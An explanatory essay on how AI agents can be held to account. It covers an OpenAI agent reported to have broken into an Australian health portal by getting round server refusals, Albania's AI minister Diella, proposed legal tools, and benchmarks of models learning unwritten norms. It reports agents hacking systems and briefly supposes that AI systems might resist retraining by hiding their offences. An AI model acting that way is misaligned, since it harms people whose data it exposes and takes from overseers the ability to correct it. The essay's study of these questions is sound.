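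This should have been an easy case for holding an organisation responsible. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it, so it had no customer or supplier to blame. Yet almost twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told Australia. The company found the breach during a review of its agents' past behaviour, which it began after some of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

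Sanctions followed once the news was public. Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear.

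Kwon began by apologising, saying that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Tracing the machine's actions to its owner therefore depended on the owner reporting itself. The government was considering making such reports compulsory, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome that rule.

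Kwon said OpenAI would now notify anyone affected at once, even with incomplete information. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had added precautions to its training environments. It also monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they weren't meant to. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that in the week before the hearing, this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

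This is good evidence that OpenAI changed its behaviour, since it went from taking months to report a hack to taking two days, but much weaker evidence that its agents changed. If the New South Wales hack was as recent as Kwon's account suggests, an OpenAI agent was still breaking into government systems after Albanese's public criticism. An alarm can limit the damage an agent does without making it more likely to accept a refusal. OpenAI might use the incidents its alarms detect to train better-behaved models, and Kwon said it now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power for alignment. But he didn't give the inquiry a before-and-after comparison of how often its agents get round refusals.

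It is also hard to say how much Australia's disapproval contributed. OpenAI had begun its review because of Hugging Face, before Australia knew anything. The faster notification is easier to credit to Australia, because Albanese and the inquiry complained about the delay. Australia also protected itself without changing the agent. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

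In October, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. A person who read private files by deliberately getting round a server's refusals might well have committed a crime, but the agent isn't a person and OpenAI says it didn't intend what the agent did. Information Age reports that the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

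### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would fight corruption in public procurement. He later told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). He was praising Diella for having nothing at stake, which is what sceptics complain about in machines. This makes a minister hard to bribe or threaten, but also hard to punish if it favours the wrong bidder.

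The title gave Diella no powers of its own. The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages, and the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026.

The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), it found that Diella is a software platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and that the decrees didn't make it a member of the cabinet. The court also held, as a general principle, that using a technological tool cannot create or transfer public powers, so the official or public body that holds a power always answers for what it does through AI.

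The court very clearly endorsed the view that people must answer for machines. But it didn't decide whether Diella's appointment was constitutional, so Diella keeps its title. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the judges found they had no jurisdiction to rule on the grounds the opposition had chosen. Two judges dissented and would have struck the passages down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

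Only people have been sanctioned in connection with Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The agency's head and her deputy were under house arrest when von Rechenberg reported on the case in *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?*. The accusations concern the officials' own conduct, not anything Diella did, but they show why it matters who controls a machine, even one that nobody can bribe. A lecturer in Tirana told von Rechenberg that Diella could become a well-disguised instrument of abuse if the people who programmed it are corrupt.

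Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella, says she agreed to their use for the chatbot but not for a minister. According to Ta Nea, strangers now call her Diella in the street and take her for a member of the government, and she has been harassed online. She is a moral crumple zone, but unlike Elish's pilots, she has never operated the system. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026) lists the defendants in her lawsuit as the cabinet, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, and if Bisha wins, the government may have to give Diella a different face.

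Diella has done little as a minister that anyone could correct. Rama has said that it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, he presented a new procurement system in November 2026 in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella would manage a file on each business. A second AI system, Gjoni, would join Diella.

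Criticism may have influenced these plans. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported Rama's promise that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, and that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". He presented this as an answer to the debate that followed his original announcement. If he keeps the promise, public disapproval will have changed the system, through the politician responsible for it, before it has awarded any contracts.

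The court's principle will be harder to apply once the system is in use. Suppose Diella's file on a company contains an error, Gjoni rates the company as a high risk, and an official with 50 other tenders to review signs the rejection. On the court's reasoning, the body or official with the legal power to reject the bid must answer for it. That could be the official who signed, but she may have had no practical way to find the error, and punishing her would not correct the file.

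## What sanctioning a machine requires, and how it differs from sanctioning a person

When a system like Diella makes a mistake, someone has to correct the system, no matter who is held responsible. The owner of a machine that acts alone for days at a time may not know what needs correcting.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must be able to sanction AI agents directly, as well as their owners. They imagine a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Walmart could sometimes have prevented the killings by hiring or supervising more carefully, but often it couldn't, because no manager knew about the employee's private aims. The employee knew the plan and could have dropped it, so the law threatens the employee too. Similarly, an owner may choose and instruct an AI agent carefully and still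 be unable to foresee its decisions, and watching every decision would take so much work that there would be little point in having an agent.

This assumes that a sanction can affect an AI agent the way it affects an employee. A sanction works so quickly on people that nobody needs to analyze how it works, but doing so helps when the sanction is applied to a machine.

### From offence to changed conduct

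When a man pushes into a café queue, draws a glare and waits his turn the following week, this is what has happened:

1. Somebody noticed the violation.
2. They traced it to someone they could identify.
3. Their disapproval reached him in a form he registered.
4. The effect outlasted the glare.
5. He behaved differently the next time.
6. The other customers learned that people enforce the norm.

When a man pushes into a queue and people glare at him, his body and memory largely ensure that the person who pushed in is also the one who feels the glare and the one who comes back a week later. Nothing guarantees this for a machine, so engineers or lawmakers may have to link the offence, the sanction and the later behaviour separately.

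A machine's violations can be harder or easier to notice than a person's. A chatbot may insult people in thousands of private conversations, and the only witness to each insult takes it for a fluke. But a computer, unlike a person, can keep a full record of what it did. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal by reviewing its agents' past behaviour. Such a record helps only if someone reads it, and the machine's owner usually holds it.

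Machines differ most from people in how hard they are to trace. Arbel and colleagues describe a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap open-source agents that probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household's traffic has been passing through a defence contractor's network. The logs record a version of the assistant that nobody will claim, the open-source agents no longer exist, and it isn't clear how many agents took part. Some agents might also be concealing their activity, and starting another copy of a program is far easier than stealing a human identity.

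Disapproval has to take a form that its target can register. A program that receives only text cannot register a glare. A language model may register a written rebuke more reliably than a person does, because a person can be too angry or embarrassed to listen. Silence is hard for both to interpret. A user who leaves mid-conversation may be offended, satisfied or out of time, and somebody has to decide how the system should interpret her leaving.

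Embarrassment from a sanction stays with a person whether or not she wants it to, but a chatbot without memory carries nothing from one conversation to the next. Even when a sanction has a lasting effect, its target may learn the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare training a model to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn not to urinate there but conclude that the bedroom is allowed.

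Onlookers can learn from a sanction even if its target learns nothing, so people who scold a chatbot in public can teach one another what their group condemns. Other AI agents will learn it too, but only if the scolding appears in what they read or train on.

### One insult, a thousand copies

Suppose a gardening forum answers questions with an AI agent that runs as 1,000 copies of the same model, each handling a different conversation. A member, Maria, asks why her tomatoes are splitting, and one copy calls her an idiot for watering them badly. The forum's possible responses to the insult differ in how many copies they change and how long the change lasts.

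| Response | Copies it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Maria rebukes the copy in the conversation | One | Until the conversation ends, or grows so long that the rebuke drops out of view |
| The operator stores a note about the insult | Every copy that retrieves the note, from one to all 1,000 | Until someone deletes the note |
| The operator retrains the model | Every copy that moves to the new version | Until someone retrains or replaces the model again |
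| A supplier cuts off data, computing power or network access | Every copy that depends on that supply | Until the supplier restores it |
| The operator forfeits a deposit | None directly | The money is gone for good, but the copies change only if someone acts on the loss |
| A registrar strikes the agent off a register | Every copy using that registration | Until the agent obtains another |

Maria's rebuke is the response that most resembles a glare in a café, but it doesn't reach the other 999 copies, so any of them could insult the next member. If the operator can spread a correction to every copy, the forum can correct one offence and change hundreds of agents that have never committed it, which no café can do. Mistaken corrections spread just as easily. If the copy was only quoting Maria's own joke about herself and the operator misread the exchange, all 1,000 copies learn a rule that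 nobody wanted.

A stored note can be very specific, which suits a rule that holds only on this forum. But a copy has to retrieve the note at the right moment, and one filed under tomatoes may not come up when someone asks about roses. Retraining doesn't depend on retrieval, but Leibo and colleagues warn that such methods are slow and expensive. They expect the best systems to combine written rules with changes to the network. Constitutional AI already does both. Developers write principles in plain language, and an AI system's feedback based on those principles guides the model's training.

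Cutting off an agent's resources limits what it can do but does not necessarily change how it tends to behave. Leibo and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's access to communication networks, making it pay for its computing, or giving it a bank account that shuts down when it is empty. If the forum disconnected its agent for a week, no copy could insult anyone in that time. A human member banned for a week would have time to think about the ban, but all 1,000 copies of the agent would come back unchanged unless the agent had some record of the suspension and the reason for it.

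### Whether retraining is a sanction

An employer can send a rude shop assistant on a course but can't alter her brain overnight to make her polite. Retraining a model is closer to altering her brain. Leibo and colleagues put retraining in the same category as scrapping the model and installing one trained on different data, which is comparable to dismissing the shop assistant.

Retraining a model can be a repair or a lesson, depending on why people do it and what they train the model on. An engineer who discovers that insults from a comedy site got into the training data by accident, and retrains the model without them, is repairing it. When the operator trains the model on several hundred rebukes that members have written, the retraining is a lesson, because the model learns from the rebukes what people disapprove of.

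Retraining can also be part of a sanction. The operator might post a notice on the forum explaining that it has withdrawn the agent for retraining because the agent insulted Maria. The notice expresses disapproval, and everyone who reads it learns that the forum doesn't tolerate insults. Without the notice, members would learn nothing from the retraining. If convention determines what counts as disapproval, as Leibo and colleagues hold, then a number used in training to make insults less likely doesn't count as disapproval by itself.

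In their work on personhood, Leibo and colleagues write that sanctions can deter others, satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty system out of service, and reform the offender. They think reform may matter most. Retraining is well suited to reform because it can weaken the agent's tendency to insult people whether or not the agent cooperates. It does less to satisfy the wish for justice, since Maria might have preferred an apology.

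Retraining deters only an agent that expects it and would rather avoid it. Arbel and colleagues note that AI systems may resist changes to their goals, since a system whose goals change will probably not achieve its current ones. Such a system would have a reason to avoid offences that lead to retraining, but an equally good reason to hide them. An agent indifferent to retraining is much easier to reform. Sceptics who think a sanction needs a target with something at stake would say that retraining an indifferent agent does not punish it, though that might not matter to the forum's operator.

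Retraining may also replace an agent rather than reform it. Haugeland's beehive was still the same hive after its punishment. If the forum's agent keeps its memories, its duties and most of its habits after retraining, members can reasonably say that it has improved, but if it keeps only its name, they are dealing with a new agent.

### What it takes to deter

An insult seldom profits anyone, but many other offences do. Suppose an agent that trades on an online market can gain 100 by breaking a rule, and the market detects one violation in five. If the agent weighs its average gains against its average losses, a penalty $P$ deters it only if

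$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,P > 100, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > 500.$$

If an AI system gains 100 from a violation and the market catches one violation in five, the penalty must exceed 500 to make violations unprofitable. A penalty of 300 would cost the system 60 on average and leave it 40 ahead. An order to hand back the 100 counts towards the 500, so adding a fine of a little over 400 would be enough. If the market caught half of all violations instead, any penalty above 200 would be enough.

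Arbel and colleagues think that competent agents will respond to sums like these. Agents already try another route when one fails and move work to the cloud when the local computer is too slow, and a fine is one more cost to plan around. The researchers have built an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and see how language models adjust. Responding to penalties does not require consciousness, since even bacteria swim away from toxins.

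The agent has to know about the penalty, and the penalty has to hinder something it is trying to do. If the market takes a fine from the owner's account a month later, an agent whose only goal is to finish today's trades has no reason to avoid it. An agent that treats fines as a cost will commit the offence whenever it gains more than the fine, as some delivery companies do when they park illegally.

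The calculation fails if the agent can abandon its account, leave nothing of value behind and open another under a new name for 10. A penalty of 600, or even 6,000, then costs it at most 10. On average a violation costs it 2, and it comes out 98 ahead.

Online communities had this problem before AI agents did. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed communities in which people could get new names for free. They found that such communities have to treat newcomers with suspicion, because any newcomer may be an old offender. Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage until they have earned some trust. Charging for names would help, and so would giving each person a single permanent name, though that rule is harder to enforce on a program than on a person.

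A deposit avoids the problem by taking the money in advance. Suppose each account requires a deposit of 510, which the agent forfeits if the market catches it breaking the rule. The agent then saves nothing by abandoning the account. An honest agent gets its deposit back when it leaves and loses only the interest it could have earned, about 25 a year at 5 per cent.

A deposit may also fail to deter an AI system that runs as many copies. If 1,000 copies trade under one account and all break the rule before anyone can react, together they gain 100,000 and forfeit 510. The market would have to require a larger deposit for each additional copy or limit how many copies can share an account.

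### Deciding who the offender is

The market can charge for each agent only if there is a way to determine where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. *Thin identity* means connecting every action of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose goals led to the offence.

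The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the authorities have to learn to tell the sisters apart. If instead both sisters are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty has done and give Betty her savings so that no court can seize them. The authorities then have to punish both sisters, because for practical purposes they are a single agent.

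The forum's 1,000 copies could resemble either pair. If they share a goal, shutting down the copy that insulted Maria hardly affects that goal, because the other 999 are still pursuing it. If each copy is concerned only with its own conversation, the operator has to find the one that insulted her. The operator can't tell which is the case by counting programs, because copies of one model can have conflicting tasks and models from different companies can work towards the same end.

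Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could grant limited permissions to others, for example to sign contracts worth up to £50. The owner would have to be an identifiable human, so every certificate would lead back to a person, as thin identity requires.

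Thick identity would emerge from the agents' own interests. Almost any goal requires money, energy and above all computing power, and A-corps would hold these resources. A managing agent that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals might lose its resources, so it would have good reason to vet and audit its subordinates. An A-corp whose managers chose subordinates badly would waste its resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue fairly coherent goals, which a fine would make harder to achieve. If an A-corp ran the forum's agent, Maria could complain to the A-corp without knowing which copy had insulted her. Its managers would have a reason to correct every copy that might do the same.

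This is a clever way to avoid drawing the boundaries between agents by hand, but it requires agents to be more consistent than many are today. Competition also takes time to remove badly run firms, and by then they may have no money left to compensate their victims. It favours firms that use their resources well, so it favours law-abiding firms only if breaking the law is unprofitable. The penalty for the trading agent's violation would therefore still have to be above 500.

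The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent bad behaviour, both by AI agents and by the people who use them. Because a criminal would prefer an agent without a certificate, Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. They suggest imposing requirements at points that an agent can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power.

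The registers that Leibo and colleagues describe could also make it harder for a sanctioned agent to return under a new name. A register could record which agent created which, so that a new agent inherits part of its creator's reputation. It could also place any new agent from a sanctioned operator on probation. Probation resembles the suspicion of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described, but it can be limited to newcomers with a known link to an offender. If a registrar struck an agent off, other agents would have to refuse to deal with it or face sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare the struck-off agent to a medieval outlaw, whom anyone could punish without breaking the law.

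They also want identities to be non-transferable. If a credential proving that its holder is human became valuable to AI agents, poor people might sell theirs. An AI agent that bought one could then escape its own record by passing as a person.

A register would mainly help the forum's moderators trace the agent. They could look up who runs it and whether other communities have complained about it, but the entry wouldn't make any of the agent's copies more polite.

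### Learning from ordinary disapproval

People rarely go to court or write to a registrar over a single insult; they respond to small offences with small sanctions. Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems learn continually from these small sanctions. Each community or app would start with a copy of a general model and keep its own version, which would continue learning from its users. An agent on a gardening forum could learn never to call anyone an idiot, while one on a comedy forum could learn that members use the word affectionately.

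Local versions matter because the same words can be hostile in one group and friendly in another. Leibo and colleagues cite research which found that software often rates drag queens' posts as highly toxic. The posts contain words that would be insults elsewhere but are playful among their intended readers. There is also evidence that people who share a writer's social identity judge more accurately whether a post is toxic.

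A "sanction now" button would be the simplest way to collect disapproval, but pressing it wouldn't show what the agent had done wrong. Leibo and colleagues would prefer software that detects disapproval in what people write and do. Researchers have trained networks to predict which emoji accompanies a message, and these predictions give a fairly detailed picture of the message's emotional tone. A system could combine them with other signs, such as a user ending or restarting a conversation. Communities also differ in how they show disapproval. For example, members of one may click a dislike button that members of another ignore.

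The agent could also learn from sanctions against people, by studying what got members banned in the past and how members rebuke one another. It might then learn a norm before breaking it, like the customer who watched a man walk to the back of the line. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would take too much data to be practical if the examples are good, and they expect communities to supply good ones.

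Detecting anger is easier than detecting disapproval of a violation. A member may be furious because the agent has correctly told her that her pear tree is dying, or because it won't help her poison a neighbour's cat. If the agent treated every angry reply as a sanction, it would learn to flatter and give in to people. To tell whether she was sanctioning it, the agent would need to work out what she was angry about and whether others on the forum would take her side.

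### When users teach the wrong norms

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who talked to it. Some users worked together to teach it offensive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Leibo and colleagues think this was foreseeable. Tay had no way to judge which users were credible, so a small group could easily manipulate it.

They suggest that developers test any learning system against coordinated attacks before releasing it. The system should also check whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the community's norms before it learns from her. Finally, the operator can keep the system from acting on a newly learned norm until the new version has passed its tests.

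Credibility is difficult to judge. Suppose the gardening forum has 2,000 regular members who each object to an insult once a month, and 50 attackers who each praise insults 100 times a month. If the agent counts messages, the attackers win by 5,000 to 2,000. If it counts each account once, they lose by 50 to 2,000. But if accounts are easy to open, the attackers can open 3,000 and win again. People can therefore use new accounts to distort sanctions, and agents can use them to escape sanctions.

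The forum could give more weight to members who have taken part for years. An attack would then take much more time and resources, but the policy would also entrench those members' views. If some of them routinely belittle beginners, the agent will learn that this is acceptable, and the beginners' complaints will count for little. Delay is also a problem, because the agent may keep using a word that members have recently come to find offensive while a new norm waits for approval.

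Neither remedy helps if the community itself has vile norms. An extremist network could teach its agent to deny the Holocaust without anyone attacking the system. Leibo and colleagues would make the company that supplies the general model responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. They admit that deciding what else the company may forbid will be very hard, since a powerful company can also overstep what people consider its proper role.

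### When too few people bother

Most members may never correct the agent. A polite agent benefits everyone on the forum, including those who did nothing to make it polite, and one member's use of it doesn't reduce what others get. Economists call this a public good and expect people to contribute too little to it.

Suppose a clear correction takes a minute to write and spares each of the 2,000 regular members one second of irritation. Together they save more than half an hour, so the correction is well worth writing. But the member who writes it spends a minute to save herself one second, so every member will be tempted to leave it to somebody else.

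Leibo and colleagues point to a motive that could partly make up for this. A person who delivers a rebuke also shows that she belongs to the group, which can earn her the other members' trust. This works better when other people can see the rebuke. Maria gains no one's trust by correcting the agent in a private conversation.

People could also choose communities that expect as much effort from them as they are willing to give. Leibo and colleagues take this idea from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued that people move to places that provide the public goods they want. They acknowledge that this approach works only if moving is easy. Someone who has spent ten years making friends on a forum may put up with a rude agent to stay there.

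A company that sells a writing assistant has a financial reason to keep it well behaved and can pay people to correct it. A forum run by volunteers may do better to let its agent learn from the rebukes members already give one another, which takes no extra effort. This works only if members rebuke one another often enough and the agent can tell what each rebuke was for.

Low participation also makes an attack much easier. Fifty attackers with one account each have little effect if all 2,000 regular members correct the agent, but they are in the majority if only 20 members do.

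## Whether current systems learn unwritten norms from sanctions

Even clear corrections from a forum's members can fail if the forum's AI agent can't infer which rule they want it to follow. People can easily overestimate how well current systems infer rules from corrections, because a language model may have learned a norm from its training data rather than from anyone's disapproval. That data includes many descriptions of funerals, job interviews and queues. To test whether a model can learn a norm from sanctions, researchers have to place it in an unfamiliar group with a rule that can't have appeared in its training data.

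### Norms that people have written about

In a January 2023 survey, 555 Americans rated how appropriate it was to do things such as cry on a bus or laugh at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. The survey paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, and each person rated 50 of them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

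OpenAI's GPT-4.5 missed the average by a mean of 0.68 points, and all 555 people missed it by more. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the average than at least 98 per cent of the people. The people were at a slight disadvantage because they had to give whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the models' estimates too, every model still beat at least 96 per cent of the people.

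The comparison is also unfair to the people because the models had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own. Suppose a woman knows that most Americans tolerate eating on buses but finds it disgusting herself. If she rates it 2 and the average is 5, she counts as three points wrong, even though she knows the norm. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be.

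In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same research group later ran a fairer comparison, asking 320 people to estimate the average American rating, as the models did. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating behaviour as simply right or wrong. But different people made different mistakes, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

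Some of these shared mistakes seem to come from misreading the situation. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymn books and prayers, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. All four models in the 2025 study rated mumbling at the cinema at least two points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflected mumbling's bad reputation and missed that it is the most considerate way to talk during a film.

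The models are much less accurate about how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5 and three newer models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people across 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their estimates had an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

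The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary activities such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about how cultures differ over vulgarity. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly of students, so it is an imperfect standard. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates, and asking models in the local language helped only modestly.

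Models do very well on American norms, which people have described at length, and less well on differences that people seldom write about. This would make sense if they learn familiar norms mainly from text. A particular office, forum or café may have rules that nobody has written down.

### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn unwritten norms. Hadfield, who has long argued that AI agents need normative competence, is a coauthor. The study uses a simulated café on a grid with 50 invented norms, all silly rules that a newcomer couldn't guess from common sense.

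Twelve of the norms restrict where agents may go, for instance by forbidding one of the three exits. Eleven govern how or when agents move, for instance by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a left bend or a zigzag. The other eleven allocate seats, doors or space, sometimes by shirt colour.

Only one norm applies at a time. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, which holds six to ten agents, and has errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. Simple programs control the other agents. All but one of these agents know the norm, so the newcomer can watch both obedience and punishment. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

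The newcomer then uses its final belief in six tests. Three take place in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a different layout, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A newcomer passes a test only if it completes both goals without breaking the norm. The table shows the percentage of tests each newcomer passed.

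| Newcomer | Same café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |

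The models had more trouble learning the norm than following it. In the café tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time when it had to work out the norm and 90.7 per cent of the time when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, so it failed mostly by breaking the norm along the way.

Still, the strongest models did learn something. A program that knew nothing of the norm and took the shortest route never succeeded. The best reinforcement-learning agent did much worse than Claude Opus 5, despite training for a million steps on each norm. What the strongest models learned also carried over to a new café layout, where Claude Opus 5 scored only four percentage points lower.

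The human score needs more care. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so on average four people tried each norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each. As a simplified illustration, suppose everyone has the same chance $p$ of mastering any given norm. The chance that at least one person in four masters it is

$$1-(1-p)^4,$$

which is already about 88 per cent when $p$ is 41 per cent. On those assumptions, a typical person would do worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues collected the human results to check that people can solve the tasks, which they do show. They don't show that people in general are better at this than the best model.

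### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked the newcomers' beliefs, using a language model to grade how closely each belief matched the real norm. Human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of the grades they checked. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms and being punished.

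The newcomer's beliefs improved most after it received a red X itself, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after other agents followed the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none of those moves received an X. The model dropped the rule only when one of its own moves received an X.

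Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had learned mainly by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own violations. These self-reports may not be accurate.

The models' weakness may partly reflect how they received the evidence. The prompt stated in words when the newcomer had drawn a sanction, and its memory recorded those occasions. But other agents' sanctions appeared as red marks in the picture of the current step. A model that overlooked a mark, or didn't mention it in its reasoning, couldn't look it up later. Researchers could measure how much this matters by listing every agent's sanctions in the text and running the test again.

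An agent that has to break a rule to learn it harms other people in the process. If an agent on the gardening forum ran as 1,000 copies without a shared memory, it might have to insult 1,000 members before every copy learned not to.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most effective training, which taught it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, raised its success rate from zero to 13.7 per cent. Its beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

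### Rules that nobody enforces

A newcomer may also come to believe in rules that don't exist. Li and colleagues broke down the final beliefs of Claude Opus 5 into separate rules and found that 43 per cent had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one run, the model correctly worked out that the queue bends left, but it also concluded that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep clear of certain areas.

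Extra rules of this kind may do little harm while an agent only follows them. A customer who thinks the café forbids standing near the window can still queue correctly. But if she also enforces that rule, she will scold people who have done nothing wrong.

A model can invent a rule by mistaking a common habit for a norm. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would do this with eight norms it had already mastered. They also gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both of which forbade agents to use a certain door. For one of these two, it interpreted the pauses as agents queueing or giving way to one another. So a strong model can often tell a norm from a habit, at least for norms it has already learned without the distraction.

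### "No response."

Smaller models did much worse at this in *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield also co-wrote. The newcomer has to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. It can improve its answers by debating with two other agents, but they share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." For example, a message may have to contain a dagger symbol, use the word "line" exactly twice or replace "and" with the invented word "drendal".

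This tells the newcomer much less than a red X on the move that broke the rule. The newcomer has to work out which feature of a whole message was wrong, so the sanction is closer to the silence and avoidance that people often use. The newcomer can also learn by observing, because in some rounds it only watches the other agents, who always follow the norm.

The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, which is small by current standards, with about four billion parameters. The researchers first gave it only a memory of the last ten debates, including examples of messages that followed the norm. It rarely followed the norm and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Its size can't fully explain why it rarely followed the norm, because a frontier Claude Sonnet model with only a memory of this kind rarely did either.

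The researchers then added a "normative module", which edits the newcomer's draft before the other agents see it and can use a more powerful model. They tried four designs. The simplest, Direct Edit, rewrites the draft to match examples of the other agents' messages. Infer + Edit first writes down the apparent rule and then applies it. The Contrastive module compares messages that followed the norm with drafts that drew "No response." The Theory of Mind module tracks what each other agent seems to believe about the norm, and revises its own view after every debate.

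The modules made a large difference. The simplest, Direct Edit, was the most reliable, with the newcomer following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Results also depended on the model inside the module. Across the four designs, the newcomer followed the norm about 69 per cent of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models, and about 35 per cent with each of the other two. The gap was especially large for Infer + Edit, at 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 and 6 per cent with the others.

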